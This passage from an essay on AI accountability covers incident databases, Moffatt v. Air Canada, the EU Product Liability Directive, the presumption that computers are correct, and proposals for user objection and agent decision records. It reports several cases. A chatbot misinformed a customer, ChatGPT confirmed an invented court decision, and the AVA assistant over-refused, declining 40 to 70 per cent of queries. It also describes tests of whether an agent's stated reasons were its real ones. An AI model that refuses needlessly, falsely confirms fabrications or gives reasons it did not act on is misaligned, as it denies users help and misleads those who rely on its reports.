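The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, now lists more than a thousand incidents. Volunteers submit them, mostly from news reports, and editors review them. Usually, then, someone has already noticed the harm, connected it with AI and interested a journalist before an incident is listed. Developers can use the database to learn which kinds of failure to test for, but it rarely brings a new error to light. Nobody seems to have a figure for AI comparable to the 94 per cent for drugs, and producing one would be hard without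 knowing how many people AI systems have harmed.

Legal duties to report AI incidents are narrow. American manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, whether or not the device contains AI. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. California has required developers of such models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, normally within 15 days. California's definition of these incidents covers catastrophic risks and loss of control over a model, so it would not include a chatbot's misleading answer about liver tests, even if many people read it.

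### Making someone pay

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website, which said that the reduction did not apply to completed travel. The airline refused his claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more accurate than another.

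Such a ruling does not bind other courts, but it gives companies a reason to read their chatbots' answers. Moffatt discovered the error when the airline refused to pay, and the case was unusually easy to prove because he had a screenshot that anyone could compare with the airline's own page.

Helen would need much more help from the law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, defines software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. If these rules covered the software behind Helen's dose, she would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

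1. Helen presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
2. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the software was defective.
3. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically goes with such a defect. A burn goes well with an excessive dose.
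4. If the matter is so technical that Helen still faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or a causal link, the court must presume what she can't prove, provided she shows that it is likely.

The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. It can't escape liability merely because a later update introduced the defect, if it controlled that update.

The Directive also presumes a defect after an "obvious malfunction", but this doesn't help with a silent error. Helen has to suspect the software before she can take the first step. She can demand only evidence that exists, so a manufacturer that never kept logs has little to disclose. However, lawyers advising manufacturers seem to expect companies to keep more records because of the Directive. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) recommends that companies preserve evidence about safety, performance and decisions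 in a form they can easily retrieve.

The rules cover injury, damage to property not used only for work, and the loss of private data. They do not cover bad career advice from a language model, for example, according to Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*. Moffatt's lost money would not be covered either. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that information such as e-books is not a product. Courts may therefore have to decide whether a chatbot that recommends a poisonous salt is defective software or has only supplied bad information.

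The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Claims outside the product rules therefore depend mostly on national law.

Each member state has to put the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, with less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve other countries had drafts. Germany published its act on 27 October. Matheson reports that Ireland still had no published draft in early December. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company.

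Legal 500 reports that Britain's Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI systems as products. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, so any change is still some time away.

Liability may discourage people from offering useful systems. At a hearing described in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), a representative of German business warned that the draft law protected trade secrets poorly, which could make products more expensive and harm Germany as a business location. A consumer representative thought the draft too weak and wanted a right to evidence before going to court. There are no figures on how many useful systems companies would withhold, and that harm would also be hard to see because patients wouldn't know what tools they were missing. Computer Weekly cites a survey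 in which 53 per cent of German firms named legal obstacles and uncertainty as a barrier to using AI. Clear liability rules might reduce some of that uncertainty.

Liability can also discourage incident reporting. German courts will be able to order third parties, including the authorities that supervise products, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, but a company may still report no more than it must if it expects a claimant's lawyer to obtain what it tells a regulator. Aviation avoids much of this problem by protecting people who report incidents.

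### When the court trusts the computer

The English presumption that computers work correctly, which made it so hard for the subpostmasters to defend themselves, has nearly the opposite effect to the Directive's presumptions. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, points out that the presumption also matters elsewhere, such as in payment disputes. *The Post Office Horizon IT scandal* (2020) calls it "absurd".

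In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the legal presumption about computer evidence in criminal cases. The ministry's paper, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right" until someone shows otherwise.

If prosecutors had to prove that every computer worked, trials that depend on a breath test or a speed camera could become slow and expensive. PROBabLE Futures' *Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (2025), from a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposes three levels of scrutiny, with the strictest for complex probabilistic systems, a lighter one for semi-automated technologies, and the lightest for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. The burden of proof would move to the prosecution and its expert witnesses. This seems a sensible way to limit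 the cost, but the Horizon system was ordinary accounting software, and a court might easily have put it in one of the lower levels.

### What a person needs in order to object

Going to court is a slow way to correct an AI system. Karnatak and colleagues want users to be able to object while they are deciding whether to rely on an output. Users would need to be able to check that a source supports the claim, see why the system chose that source, and correct the output if it is wrong. The system would also have to keep its warnings when a user asks again. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a warning in the first answer would have been little use if ChatGPT had still confirmed that the invented decision was real when the lawyer asked.

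Karnatak and colleagues also propose "calibrated friction", or slowing users down in proportion to the risk. An interface might let a user copy a restaurant tip immediately but require her to open the source before she acts on a drug dose. The trigger should be a signal such as disagreement between sources rather than the model's stated confidence, which tends to be high whether or not the model is right.

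Friction slows people down, and they learn to click past it. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed research on drug safety alerts in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of them. Karnatak and colleagues report a related problem with AVA, an AI assistant for policy researchers. When it had about 50 reports to draw on, it declined to answer 40 to 70 per cent of the time, and users concluded that it wasn't much good. With more than 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10 per cent of the time, and users could take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing. Warnings probably work best when they are rare and usually justified. The framework is a set of principles, and nobody has tested whether systems that follow it expose more errors.

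More specifically, Lumbroso (2026) proposes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that AI agents record each choice that matters in the tasks people delegate to them. The record should include the options, the agent's recommendation, its reasons, its confidence and the condition under which it would have chosen differently. Without such a record, a person who approves the agent's work may be approving something that nobody could explain.

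Suppose Omar's agent books clinic A instead of clinic B. It records that it chose A because A can see him within two weeks, and that it would choose B if A's wait were longer than a month. In Lumbroso's test of such a record, someone who has seen only the record predicts what the agent would do if A's wait were six weeks. The prediction should be clinic B. The tester then gives the same model the original task twice, once unchanged and once with the six-week wait, without showing it the record. If the model picks A both times, the recorded reason may not have been the real one. The model might also have lacked some context or behaved erratically, so the result is only a reason to investigate.

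This would help with errors that look normal, because a convincing but false reason can fail a test. Lumbroso gives an example from a program he maintains. A draft record recommended changing a setting, and a collaborator who checked the stated grounds against the code found that the setting had been changed in 2022. Lumbroso doesn't claim that the method caused the discovery. He has not run the two-part test on any case or measured how much time the records take. All ten reversal conditions he examined from real use stated the consequences of a mistake instead of what would change the decision.

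Lumbroso also writes that judges in Virginia could follow or ignore a recommendation for a lighter punishment without giving a reason. Stevenson and Doleac later found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. Officials had counted how often judges complied with the guidelines, but only the later statistical analysis revealed this pattern. Lumbroso accepts that requiring reasons might not have narrowed the gap, since people can invent them afterwards.

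Omar can use a simple version of the idea by having a second system check his summary against the study. He can ask it which facts about a patient would make the lower dose unsuitable, and show his doctor the list in case surgery is missing again.
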